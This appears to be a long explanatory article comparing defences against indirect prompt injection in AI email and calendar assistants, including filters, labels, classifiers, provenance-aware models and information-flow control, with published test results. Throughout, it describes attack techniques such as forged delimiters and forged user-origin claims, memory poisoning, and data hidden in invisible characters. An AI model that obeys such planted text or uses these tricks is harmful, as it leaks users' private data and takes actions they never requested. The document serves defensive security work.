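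Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains that Copilot can't mention, summarise or base answers on external emails that a policy blocks. The service identifies outside senders from the message's metadata rather than from the model's reading of the text. Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* notes that the control is off until an administrator creates a policy, and that Copilot can still use internal emails and documents. Microsoft (2026) also applies the control to agents that companies build in Copilot Studio and publish to Copilot.

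Such a rule should block an email like the one in EchoLeak, but it would also remove everything Nadia's lawyer and landlord had sent. The rule also applies only to emails, and Outlook makes a separate calendar entry from each invitation, so blocking the email may not keep the event away from Copilot.

Another Copilot rule excludes files and emails with a sensitivity label such as "Highly Confidential", but Microsoft states that it doesn't support calendar invitations. Even if Nadia's company put that label on the planning session, the rule would not hide the rent ceiling in the session's description. Administrators can also exclude up to 1,000 web domains from the pages Copilot uses in its answers, according to Microsoft's *Domain exclusion for web grounding* (2026), but this doesn't affect invitations.

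### Three ways to read "all my meetings"

Filtering changes the meaning of the user's request. Suppose the person offering Nadia the software demonstration is a new client who wants to show her their booking system before renting a floor from her company, and "Lease renewal: final terms" comes from an attacker. The assistant could interpret "all" in three ways.

The assistant could include every event, which is what Nadia literally asked for and what happens if nobody adds a filter. The model then reads all 20 events, and Nadia hears about the client without any extra effort. She may also hear a false deadline or trigger a prompt injection.

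The assistant could leave out events from unknown senders and tell the user it has done so. If two of Nadia's 20 events come from unknown senders, the model reads the other 18 and the software adds a notice that two are missing. Nadia can then open her calendar, recognise one of the senders as a client and ask the assistant to include that event. If she overlooks the notice, she may arrive unprepared or miss the meeting. Without a notice, the summary would mislead her even in a week with no attacker, because it would present 18 meetings as all of them.

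The assistant could instead ask Nadia which events she means. The software finds the two events and shows them to her without passing their text through the model. If she chooses only the client's event, the model reads 19 events, which is the best result for this week. But Nadia manages leases, so she might well choose the one about a lease renewal too. A weekly summary would also mean up to 52 questions a year, and she may start to answer them without looking. Asking also doesn't work for a briefing that runs at seven in the morning, when nobody is there to answer.

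For someone like Nadia, the best default is for the assistant to leave out strangers' meetings and tell her it has done so. It doesn't have to wait for her answer, and she can correct a wrong omission in a few seconds. Asking first makes more sense when the user is present and strangers rarely send invitations. Leaving out strangers' meetings would remove too much of the week for a recruiter or salesperson, whose calendar may consist mostly of first meetings. A field filter that keeps the times of those meetings but hides their text would suit them better.

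### The case against filtering

Filtering out unknown senders would hide first contacts, which are often the meetings that matter most. Nadia receives 104 invitations from strangers in a year. If one contained a prompt injection, the filter would stop it but would also hide the other 103, including sales pitches she would be glad to lose and invitations from new clients.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured a similar cost in a memory system for AI agents. The system stores past conversations and retrieves the 15 entries with the highest scores for each question. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is:

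score = (a × similarity to the question) + (b × trust in the channel)

The system gave a trust score of 0.7 to the user's own conversations and 0 to text from untrusted channels. With the default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, an untrusted entry could outrank one of the user's own only if its similarity score was more than 0.175 higher (0.7 × 0.15 ÷ 0.60). Karunanidhi added false entries that imitated the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of about 0.32. The default trust weight had no measurable effect on the attack.

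Changing the weights to a = 0.45 and b = 0.35 raised the required lead to 0.544. The table compares the share of 120 questions the system answered correctly with the trust term off and with these stronger weights.

| Stored entries | No trust term | Stronger trust term |
|---|---|---|
| False entries, plus harmless untrusted ones that contain no answers | 32% | 70% |
| No false entries, but the correct answers came from untrusted channels | 86% | 4% |

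The stronger setting effectively blocked all untrusted text. This helped when that text contained nothing useful, but the system gave no correct answers when they depended on it. However, about 96% of its responses in the last test stated that it lacked the information.

Nadia's new client is like an entry in that last test. If she asked "When is the new client coming?", a filtered assistant would find no such meeting. Because a missing calendar entry usually means that nothing is scheduled, Nadia could easily conclude that the client hadn't booked.

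Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted channels, rather than banning such text, but has not built or tested this. For Nadia, a limit of two events from strangers per summary would stop someone from filling the summary with copies of one instruction, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who needed only one invitation.

The other objection is that a sender filter lets through data from people who shouldn't be trusted, such as a prying boss or someone who has taken over a contact's account.

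These objections show that a filter can't be the only defence, but they are weaker reasons to do without one. The filter hides the client's invitation only from the assistant, so Nadia can still open it on her calendar. She is also more likely to discover a missing event than a successful injection, because she will see a notice about the event, while the injection may leave no trace in the answer. Compromised contacts can still get past the filter, but it narrows the possible attackers from anyone with an email address to people Nadia knows and whoever controls their accounts. Those attackers are still worth defending against by other means.

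Google's known-sender setting could do some of this, but only for people who choose it. Nassi and colleagues expect most users to keep the default, and suggest that Google's warning about revealing who is in their contacts may put others off. If the developer turns on a filter in the assistant by default, it protects those users too, and it doesn't have to change what they see in their calendar.

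The table compares the five filters as they would apply to Nadia's summary.

| Filter | What it stops | What it misses | What the user loses | Support in current products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Invitations from strangers | Compromised contacts, forged organisers, forwarded invitations | First contacts | Google's calendar setting; Copilot's preview control, for email only |
| Acceptance | Invitations the user hasn't accepted | Events accepted by mistake or changed later | Invitations that still need an answer | Google returns each response, but the developer must write the filter |
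| Field | Text in the removed fields | Titles, if they remain | Agendas and other details | `fields` in Google's Calendar API; Microsoft's `Calendars.ReadBasic` |
| Date | Events outside the window | Events that repeat or last for weeks | Later meetings | Date settings in both of Google's interfaces |
| Source | Planted text in emails and files | Text in the calendar itself | Background from emails and documents | Google's separate servers and scopes |

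## Telling the model which text to distrust

Even with a sender filter, Nadia's assistant reads some text she can't fully trust. If she asks it to include the new client's event, it also reads a stranger's words.

Developers can mark text from unknown senders as untrusted, train the model to rank instructions by their source, screen each item with a classifier, or cut a tool's result down to the data the request needs. All of these defences rely on a model to handle the text correctly, so they make a successful injection less likely but can't rule it out.

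### Marking retrieved text

In 2024 Hines and colleagues proposed a method called spotlighting, which changes retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. It has three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts markers before and after the text, and the developer tells the model not to obey anything between them.
- **Tagging** repeats a mark throughout the text, so the signal doesn't depend on where the text starts and ends.
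- **Encoding** converts the text into a code that the model can read but that doesn't look like an ordinary instruction.

For Nadia's summary, the software would make one of these changes to the title and description of "Lease renewal: final terms" before adding them to the context. Delimiting is the simplest, but an attacker can write a false closing marker. The event titles in the Gemini attacks imitated such markers.

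In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) found that delimiters helped only a little. They ran their tests on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Lee and colleagues used to measure covert attacks. Against the strongest of three standard attacks, delimiters lowered the success rate by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model, and 13% to 25% of attacks still succeeded. Repeating the user's request after the retrieved text worked better, but at least 11% of attacks still succeeded.

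The results also vary from one test to another. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) compared several defences on the small model LLaMA-3-8B. Delimiters cut the attack success rate from 17.2% to 4.1% on a set of maths problems, but only from 24.1% to 22.4% on a set of classification tasks. Markers made of random characters, which an attacker can't predict, cut the rate from 21.3% to 2.1% on a third set, but raised it from 17.2% to 26.6% on the maths problems.

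Marking untrusted text is still worth doing because it has almost no downside. Two of the three models that Yu and colleagues tested completed more of their ordinary tasks with delimiters than without them, which the researchers attribute to the extra emphasis on the user's instructions.

### Training the model to rank instructions

A marker helps only if the model acts on it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, also from 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained models to give some instructions priority over others. In Nadia's assistant, the developer's instructions would come first, her own request second and anything in a calendar event last. If an event description contained an instruction to delete the budget review, the model should treat it as data to summarise.

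Other developers train models on examples of attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated system to generate injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore them and answer the user's original request. The company calls this "model hardening" and reports that it lowered the attack success rate without much effect on normal tasks.

Training can be much more effective than markers. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a training method called SecAlign reduced attack success to 2% or less on three of the four test sets and to 6.9% on the other. But the model learns this behaviour from examples and may not repeat it on unfamiliar text. Meta SecAlign 8B, trained in a similar way, resisted injections in short passages but usually failed on full academic papers in Liu and colleagues' tests. A week of calendar events may also differ from the training examples.

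### What source labels achieved

Labels in the text around an item can also identify its sender to the model. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) measured how much these labels help and what happens when an attacker adds a false one.

Han tested messages between AI agents, not calendar events. An attacking agent asked another agent to install and run a tool that would let the attacker steal a decoy file. The targets were the agent programs OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each program ran on five Chinese language models, with 20 attempts per model in each condition. Han counted an attempt as a model failure if the model did not refuse, even if the program later blocked the theft.

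The weak label was one line stating that the message came through the channel agents use to contact each other. The strong label identified the sender and described the message as untrusted, and the developer's instructions explained what the label meant. In the forged condition, the attacker added a line claiming the message came directly from the user.

| Program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Strong label and forged claim |
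|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 23% |
| Hermes Agent | Not tested | 72% | 34% | 52% |

*Share of attempts in which the model failed to refuse*

An accurate label made theft much less likely, especially when it included a warning. In Claude Code, 68% of attempts ended in theft without a label, compared with 2% with the warning label.

The forged claim undid much of this benefit in Claude Code, where failures rose from 13% to 52%. With the weak label, the forged attack succeeded 49% of the time, so the stronger warning no longer gave any measurable advantage. The 52% is an average over five models, and most of the increase came from DeepSeek, whose failure rate rose by 75 percentage points, and Kimi, whose rate rose by 70. Qwen's rate did not change. These individual figures are rough because there were only 20 attempts per model.

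In OpenClaw, the forged claim had no clear effect on the strong label. The programs differ in several ways, including where they place the label and what else they put in the context, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. A developer would have to test a label in the finished assistant, because a good result in one program doesn't guarantee the same in another.

Han measured the unlabelled attacks on different days from the labelled ones, and the models may have changed in between. In an earlier study using the same attack, models in OpenClaw refused 39% of the time without a label, compared with 16% in the new measurement. In a smaller experiment completed in one day, having no label was still worse than having a weak one.

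The assistant's memory had an even larger effect than the labels. Han gave agents running on DeepSeek a record of completing a similar task before. In Claude Code with the strong label, this raised the failure rate from 10% to 80%, whereas a record of a failed attempt lowered it to zero. If a calendar assistant remembers carrying out a request from an invitation, it might be more willing to do so again.

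Labels on calendar events have the same basic weakness as Han's, because they are text in the model's context and an event's description can contain a competing claim about who wrote it. Software outside the model can store labels where an invitation cannot alter them, but the model may still misread its copy of them.

The label also has to be correct. If the software labels each event by its organiser, it will mislabel an invitation with a forged organiser, or an outsider's comment on a colleague's event. Labelling each field by its author would solve the problem with comments. Han's agents received one labelled message at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would keep track of 20 events with different labels.

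### Building the origin into the model

Zhang and colleagues changed the model itself so that the origin of each token affects the calculations. They wanted to avoid relying on the model to read labels correctly. They call the modified model a provenance-aware transformer, after the transformer design used in most language models.

The software assigns every token to one of four "rings":

| Ring | Source of the text |
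|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's instructions |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user, and data the developer chooses to trust |
| 3 | Untrusted data |

Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers. The new design adds another list that represents the token's ring. It also changes attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. For a token *i* drawing on an earlier token *j*, the attention score becomes:

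score = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B(r_i, r_j)

The first part is the usual score, which compares two lists of d numbers, q_i and k_j, that the model calculates from the tokens. The second part, B, depends only on the rings of the two tokens. The researchers initially set B to a large negative number, −δ, when the model's own output or the user's text draws on ring 3, and to zero for other combinations. They then adjusted it during training.

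The model turns scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Subtracting δ from a token's score therefore multiplies its weight by e^−δ before the rescaling. If δ were 5, an untrusted token would keep less than 1% of its original weight. The software assigns each token's ring, so an attacker can't change it by rewording an invitation.

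The researchers added this design to four existing models and trained them in two stages. The first stage used about 105,000 ordinary examples, such as conversations and maths problems, to preserve the models' general abilities. The second used about 60,000 examples, roughly 24,000 of which contained injections, to teach the models to ignore ring 3.

Across four test sets, LLaMA-3-8B originally followed between 17% and 33% of the injections. With the new design, it followed fewer than 1% on each. Much of that improvement came from the training. The design's contribution is clearer in Mistral-7B, which on one set followed 43.6% of injections originally, 17.8% after the training alone, and 0.03% with the new design as well. When the researchers switched off B in the finished LLaMA model, it followed 72% of injections on the main test, more than twice as many as the original model.

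They also tested LLaMA against attacks optimised by a computer with full access to the model. One type succeeded 50.7% of the time against the original and 1.4% against the new version. General usefulness changed little for most of the models. LLaMA's new version gave the better answer to ordinary requests 48.8% of the time, where 50% would mean it was as good as the original. Mistral's new version won only 42.7% of the time.

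These results are impressive for small models, but they don't transfer easily to a calendar summary. The design suppresses everything in ring 3, including harmless information the user wants. In the training examples and the main test, only the planted instruction was in ring 3, while the text around it was in ring 2. Nadia's software can detect that a stranger wrote an event, but not which sentence is malicious. If it put the whole event in ring 3, the assistant might be unable to tell her what the meeting was about. Like a sender filter, that would protect her but also hide the new client's meeting.

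Zhang and colleagues suggest adding more rings, or suppressing text from mixed sources less strongly and checking it with a separate detector. They have not tested either idea. Their method also requires changing and retraining the model, which a developer who rents access to a commercial model normally can't do.

### Screening items with a classifier

Another option is to check each item with an injection classifier before the model reads it. The classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that estimates whether text contains planted instructions. If it flags an item, the software can remove the item or refuse to answer.

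Injection detectors vary widely in accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the classifier PromptGuard missed between 28% and 54% of injections, depending on the test set, while DataSentinel missed at most 2.3%. These figures include injections that the assistant's own model might have ignored, so a missed injection is not necessarily a successful attack.

A classifier can also remove genuine meetings. Nadia has 20 events a week, or 1,040 a year, so a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless events would flag about ten of her genuine meetings a year. If she faced only one real attack a year, most of the warnings would be false. Screening only the 104 events from strangers would reduce the false alarms to about one a year, but would let through attacks from compromised contacts.

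In Yu and colleagues' tests, a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa stopped most injections. But with no attack present, it cut the share of tasks that the model Qwen3-32B completed from 84% to 37%. The classifier rejected any tool result whose risk score was too high. If a calendar tool returned 20 events, one suspicious description could cause the assistant to lose all of them, unless the developer screened each event separately.

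### Keeping only the needed data

Yu and colleagues propose another approach, called tool-result parsing. Tools often return more than the assistant needs, and the excess can contain an injection. If Nadia asks when she is free on Tuesday, the assistant needs the start and end times of her meetings but not their descriptions.

The method has two parts. The first, ParseData, works as follows:

1. When the assistant decides to call a tool, the software asks a language model what data it expects, what format the data should have and what values would make sense.
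2. The tool runs and returns its result.
3. A language model extracts only the data that meets those requirements, and the assistant receives that instead of the full result.

A planted instruction is unlikely to pass as a date or an email address. But a summary needs free text, which has no fixed format, so one might remain in the extracted data. To catch it, the second part, CheckTool, shows the text to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the software rejects the text or asks the model to remove the words that caused the call.

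The table shows how the defences performed on AgentDojo. "Attacks" is the success rate of the strongest attack, and "Tasks" is the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | gpt-oss-120b: attacks | gpt-oss-120b: tasks | Qwen3-32B: attacks | Qwen3-32B: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 61.9% | 29.8% | 83.5% |
| Delimiters | 23.3% | 70.1% | 25.1% | 80.4% |
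| DeBERTa classifier | 4.1% | 39.2% | 6.3% | 37.1% |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | 0.5% | 48.5% | 0.1% | 45.4% |

The combined method stopped almost every attack, but Qwen3-32B completed little more than half as many tasks as before. With ParseData alone, it completed 63.9%. Yu and colleagues found that CheckTool sometimes mistook normal data for an attempt to trigger a tool and removed information the assistant needed. A genuine invitation that asks Nadia to reply by Friday could cause the same mistake.

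The parser is also a language model that reads the stranger's text, so an injection could in principle affect what it extracts. Ordinary code can extract fields that already have a fixed format, such as an event's start time, without this risk.

Parsing doesn't help against a false value in the right format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user wants to pay a doctor, and an attacker plants a false email address for that doctor. The assistant calls the right tool but sends the money to the wrong person. Similarly, a false deadline of noon on Tuesday would pass any check that only tests for a valid date and time.

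### Google's layers in Gemini

Google combines several defences because each one misses some attacks. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (Google, 2025) describes five that the company added to the hardened Gemini model in the Gemini app and in Workspace, its office suite.

Two of these deal directly with the text the model reads. Classifiers scan items such as emails and files for malicious instructions. Gemini leaves out suspicious items and answers from the rest, or blocks the answer if all the items are suspicious. Google also adds reminders around the content, which it calls "security thought reinforcement", telling the model to do what the user asked and ignore instructions in the data.

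The other layers limit the damage or inform the user. Gemini removes suspicious links and does not load external images, which closes the route EchoLeak used. It asks for confirmation before some risky actions and shows a notice when a defence is triggered. If the classifier caught Nadia's lease invitation, she should get a warning and a summary of the other 19 events.

Google published this account in June 2025, while it was still introducing the classifiers. Miggo's attack, which probably took place that summer, got past a separate model that checked for malicious prompts.

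*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, April 2026) explains how Google updates the defences. Google finds new attacks through its own testers, automated systems and outside researchers, and collects attacks that others have published. Staff reproduce each one and add it to a catalogue. Google then generates variations with AI and uses them to retrain the classifiers, revise the reminders and harden Gemini further. Simple rules, such as which links to remove or which tools Gemini may use in sequence, are quicker to change, so Google can respond to an urgent problem before retraining anything.

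Google measures an improvement by running simulated attacks against applications such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and off. Gavish does not give the results, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes. According to the post, prompt injection can't be solved once and for all, and Google expects to keep working on it.

### Attack success rates of recent models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish some test results, often in system cards. Their tests use different attacks, tasks and ways of counting, so a lower percentage in one test than in another doesn't mean the model is safer.

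OpenAI's results cover attacks that place instructions in material such as emails, web pages, files and tool responses. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, 3.77% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.32% and 2.94% for two related models, Terra and Luna. These are averages across OpenAI's test environments, and TechRepublic notes that they do not give the probability of a real breach.

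According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol had a robustness score of 97.13% against indirect injection. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about 2.9% succeeded. The score for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, was 99.99%.

Anthropic tests Claude as a browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the scenarios were independent and typical of real use, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. On a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for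 Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

The safeguards around a model can matter more than the model itself. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives the results for Opus 4.8 in May 2026. With step-by-step reasoning on, 31.5% of hijacking attempts succeeded without added safeguards and 0.5% with them.

Anthropic had found a similar effect with Claude Opus 4.5. An automated attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic allowed the attacker 100 attempts in each test environment.

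Both companies have released newer models since these tests, so the rates above may be out of date for an assistant that uses the latest version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed Anthropic's card for those models on 11 November.

SecurityBrief UK reports that, in Google's research on Gemini, attackers who adapt to a defence do much better than fixed tests suggest. Developers also can't assume that a published attack success rate applies to their own product. A company that builds a calendar assistant on a commercial model may not get the safeguards that the vendor uses in its browser agent. For Opus 4.8, those safeguards cut successful attempts from roughly one in three to one in 200.

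## Restricting what untrusted text can influence

A model that resists 199 of 200 injections still follows one. Some designs therefore assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and use ordinary software to limit the consequences.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, other companies and several universities, compares this to the way an operating system treats a program. The operating system checks each request to open a file or use the network against rules that the program can't change, so the protection doesn't depend on the program being trustworthy. For an assistant, the requests to check are its tool calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the aim as the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

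### Labels and how they combine

To apply such rules, the software has to know where the data behind each tool call came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of label for this. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. The software sets and stores both, so the text of an invitation can't alter them.

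When an assistant makes something new from several sources, the software calculates the new label with the label join, written ⊔. For integrity, the result takes the label of the least trusted source:

trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

For confidentiality, only people who may read every source may read the result:

{Nadia, her manager, a colleague} ⊔ {Nadia, her manager, the lawyer} = {Nadia, her manager}

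Nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's answer, so the software assumes that all of them did and gives whatever the model writes the join of all the labels in its context.

Suppose Nadia chooses to trust her colleagues and the four outsiders she knows. A summary of only their 18 events is trusted. If the assistant also reads one stranger's event, the whole summary becomes untrusted, including the lines about her colleagues' meetings, because the stranger's text could have changed any of them.

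### "Now email it to my manager"

Nadia reads the summary and types "now email it to my manager". Costa and colleagues propose two rules for calls like this one:

- **Trusted action:** the software allows the call only if nothing untrusted was in the context when the model decided to make it.
- **Permitted flow:** the software allows the call only if every recipient may already read the data.

The email fails the trusted-action rule because the strangers' text is in the context. Nadia asked for an email, but the software can't determine whether the address and message the model wrote came from her request or from an attacker's instructions.

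The permitted-flow rule depends on who may read each event. If the software counts an event's organiser and guests as its readers, the manager must be listed on all 20 events for the email to pass. The lawyer's meeting may list only Nadia and the lawyer. The join would then leave Nadia as the only permitted reader, and the email would fail this rule too.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes software that allows a call that sends data if it meets either rule. Otherwise the software blocks the call or asks the user to approve it, so Nadia would have to approve her email. If her manager could already read all 20 events, the software would send the email without asking her. That would leak nothing, but the email could still contain a false deadline from the stranger's invitation.

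### Planning before reading

Having to approve something she has just asked for is annoying for Nadia. One remedy is for the planner (the model that decides which tools to call) to choose every call before it reads anything untrusted. If Nadia had asked at the start for a summary to go to her manager, the planner could have fixed three steps: fetch the week's events, summarise them, and email the result to the manager's address in the company directory. Text in an invitation couldn't then add another step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this "plan-then-execute". In a related pattern, "code-then-execute", the planner writes a short program instead of a list.

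They consider this suitable for email and calendar assistants, because the choice of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text. But the plan must be flexible. For example, if a user asks the assistant to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday, the plan can't specify in advance who those people are or how many emails to send.

A fixed plan doesn't protect the details of each step. If the assistant took the manager's address from an event description instead of the directory, an attacker could redirect the email without changing the plan. The planner also can't plan for a request that Nadia hasn't made yet. By the time she types "now email it to my manager", an ordinary assistant already has the strangers' text in its context.

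### Keeping the text away from the planner

In 2023, Willison proposed avoiding this problem by dividing the work between two models. A planner model can call tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools. Ordinary software passes data between them in variables, which are names that stand for stored values.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides only the data that would change the label of the planner's context. In Nadia's case it would work like this:

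1. The calendar tool returns 20 events. The software replaces the strangers' titles and descriptions with variable names and gives the planner the rest.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the week.
3. The software stores the summary in a new variable and shows it to Nadia.
4. When she asks for the email, the planner calls the email tool with her manager's address and the name of that variable.
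5. The software checks the call and puts the summary into the message.

The planner has not read any untrusted text, so the call now passes the trusted-action rule. The developer can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message.

The summary is still untrusted because the quarantined model read the strangers' text, and an injection there could have changed any sentence it wrote. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email with instructions to produce an empty summary. A stricter rule could require the message to be trusted as well, but it would block every summary that included a stranger's event.

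Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* that the software can't relabel the summary as trusted, because an attacker could then "launder" text by getting an assistant to summarise it. The planner can't check the summary either, since reading it would make the planner's own context untrusted.

### Reading each event separately

In the steps above, one quarantined model reads all 20 events together. An injection in "Lease renewal: final terms" could make that model leave out the meeting with the lawyer. It could also make the model hide the rent ceiling in the summary as invisible characters, which would go out with the email.

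The map-reduce pattern described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prevents this. A separate quarantined model processes each item (the "map" step), and the software then combines the results (the "reduce" step). For Nadia's calendar, each event could produce a form with four fields:

| Field | Allowed values | What fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A date and time | Ordinary code |
| Organiser | An email address or "unknown sender" | Ordinary code |
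| Topic | Leases, legal, budget, sales or other | The quarantined model |
| Reply needed | Yes or no | The quarantined model |

Ordinary code sorts the forms by time and prints one line for each. The attacker can get the false lease meeting listed as "legal" or marked as needing a reply. They can't change the lawyer's line, because the model that read the attacker's event didn't write that line. They can't learn the rent ceiling either, because it was never in the same context as their instructions.

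This protection is easy to lose in the reduce step. If another language model turns the lines into a paragraph and one of the fields allows free text, an injection could pass through that field and affect the whole summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore suggest either combining the results without a language model or limiting each field to values that can't contain an instruction, such as numbers.

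However, Nadia learns very little from this summary. "Leases, Tuesday 11:00, unknown sender, reply needed" doesn't include the purpose of the meeting. The developer could add a one-sentence description to each line and accept that an attacker controls the description of their own event. Nadia would then still see a false notice of a rent increase, but it would appear next to the words "unknown sender".

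Only the events from strangers need this treatment. One model could summarise the 18 trusted events normally, while two others each read one stranger's event. This would take two extra model calls and give Nadia a full account of most of her week.

### The email and calendar case study

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to ten kinds of assistant, including one that reads and acts on a user's email and calendar. The table shows how three designs would handle an attacker's emails or invitations.

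| Design | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The user confirms each consequential action | Many unwanted actions, if the user is vigilant | Data hidden in a message that looks normal |
| The planner fixes the plan before reading | New or reordered actions | Changes to the recipients or contents of a planned message |
| A quarantined model reads untrusted text | Instructions reaching the planner | Tampering with whatever the quarantined model writes |

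Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against skipping confirmation for emails to coworkers. An attacker can't use such an email to send data outside the company, but could use it to ask a coworker to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

An attacker can still steal data when the assistant follows a fixed plan. For example, a user might ask the assistant to find the information that an email's sender wants and send it to them. If the sender is an attacker, hidden text in the email can make the assistant search for more sensitive information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. The plan does not prevent this because it already includes searching and replying.

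A quarantined model has a similar weakness. It can't call tools, but its output can include any private data it has received, as well as new injections aimed at the assistants of whoever receives the message. The developer can reduce this risk by giving each quarantined model only the data it needs, as in the map-reduce version of Nadia's summary.

The case study is an analysis of designs, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not build the assistant or measure how often attacks succeeded.

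### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues ran such a test on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 injections succeeded. Hiding untrusted text in variables reduced this to 21. Some still succeeded because the planner could choose to open a variable and read it. When the software also enforced the label rules, none succeeded.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against the full system, but the researchers examined them and judged that none was a real injection. Across all the systems they tested, the cases they dismissed included attacks that changed some text without changing the agent's actions. Such attacks can still harm someone who relies on a summary.

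The label rules also blocked legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | No defence | Label rules only | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace, including email and calendar | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding the rules to an ordinary agent halved its results on workspace tasks. FIDES recovered more than half of that loss by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context. It did worse on travel tasks, where the rules rarely blocked the ordinary agent and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step, used the variables better and raised the travel result from 41% to 68%.

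These results are fairly encouraging for a calendar assistant. Costa and colleagues classified only 5% of the workspace tasks as requiring a choice of actions that depends on the data, compared with about 43% for banking and Slack. An assistant can't follow an instruction such as "pay the bill in this file" unless the file influences what it does, but it can summarise a week of meetings without their text influencing which actions it takes. The researchers also treated a whole type of field, such as the body of every email, as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. An assistant that trusted text written by Nadia's colleagues would need to hide less.

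Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, found that four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with no rules in force. To test the rules themselves, they simulated a completely fooled model. Whenever an injection reached one of the subagents that read data for their system, they replaced that subagent's task with the attacker's text.

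Across 735 such attacks per model, the label rules reduced the success rate from 16–42%, depending on the model, to zero. This is better evidence for the rules than a low success rate on old attacks, because the protection held even when the model followed the attacker's instructions. But the rules also lowered the share of user tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

### Endorsing an item once

A blocked call doesn't have to end the task if the user can approve it. Kolluri and colleagues, who published their system PRUDENTIA in February 2026, therefore argue that researchers should count how often an assistant has to ask for approval, because users may tire of the requests.

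PRUDENTIA extends FIDES with endorsement, the user's explicit decision to treat a particular untrusted item as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless email that lists ten tasks. If the planner reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user must approve each action separately. Endorsing the email first lets the assistant do all ten without asking again.

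The planner can also use the rules to decide when to ask for endorsement. If Nadia only wanted to read a summary, asking would be pointless because no consequential action would follow, so PRUDENTIA could open the strangers' text without asking. But that would make the context untrusted, and if Nadia later asked PRUDENTIA to email her manager, she would have to approve the email. The planner can avoid this only by predicting the second request.

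The researchers compared the systems on AgentDojo. They counted the approvals each system needed on the tasks it completed, assuming that the ordinary agent asked before every consequential action.

- With the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals. Adding label rules reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19. PRUDENTIA needed up to 2.9 times fewer than the ordinary agent, or about 17.
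- With o4-mini, FIDES needed 37 approvals and PRUDENTIA needed 19, which is 1.9 times fewer. PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks, at 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

PRUDENTIA improved on FIDES by a large margin with one model and a small margin with the other. Its advantage was clearer on tasks completed without any approval. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59% of all tasks without approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the ordinary agent.

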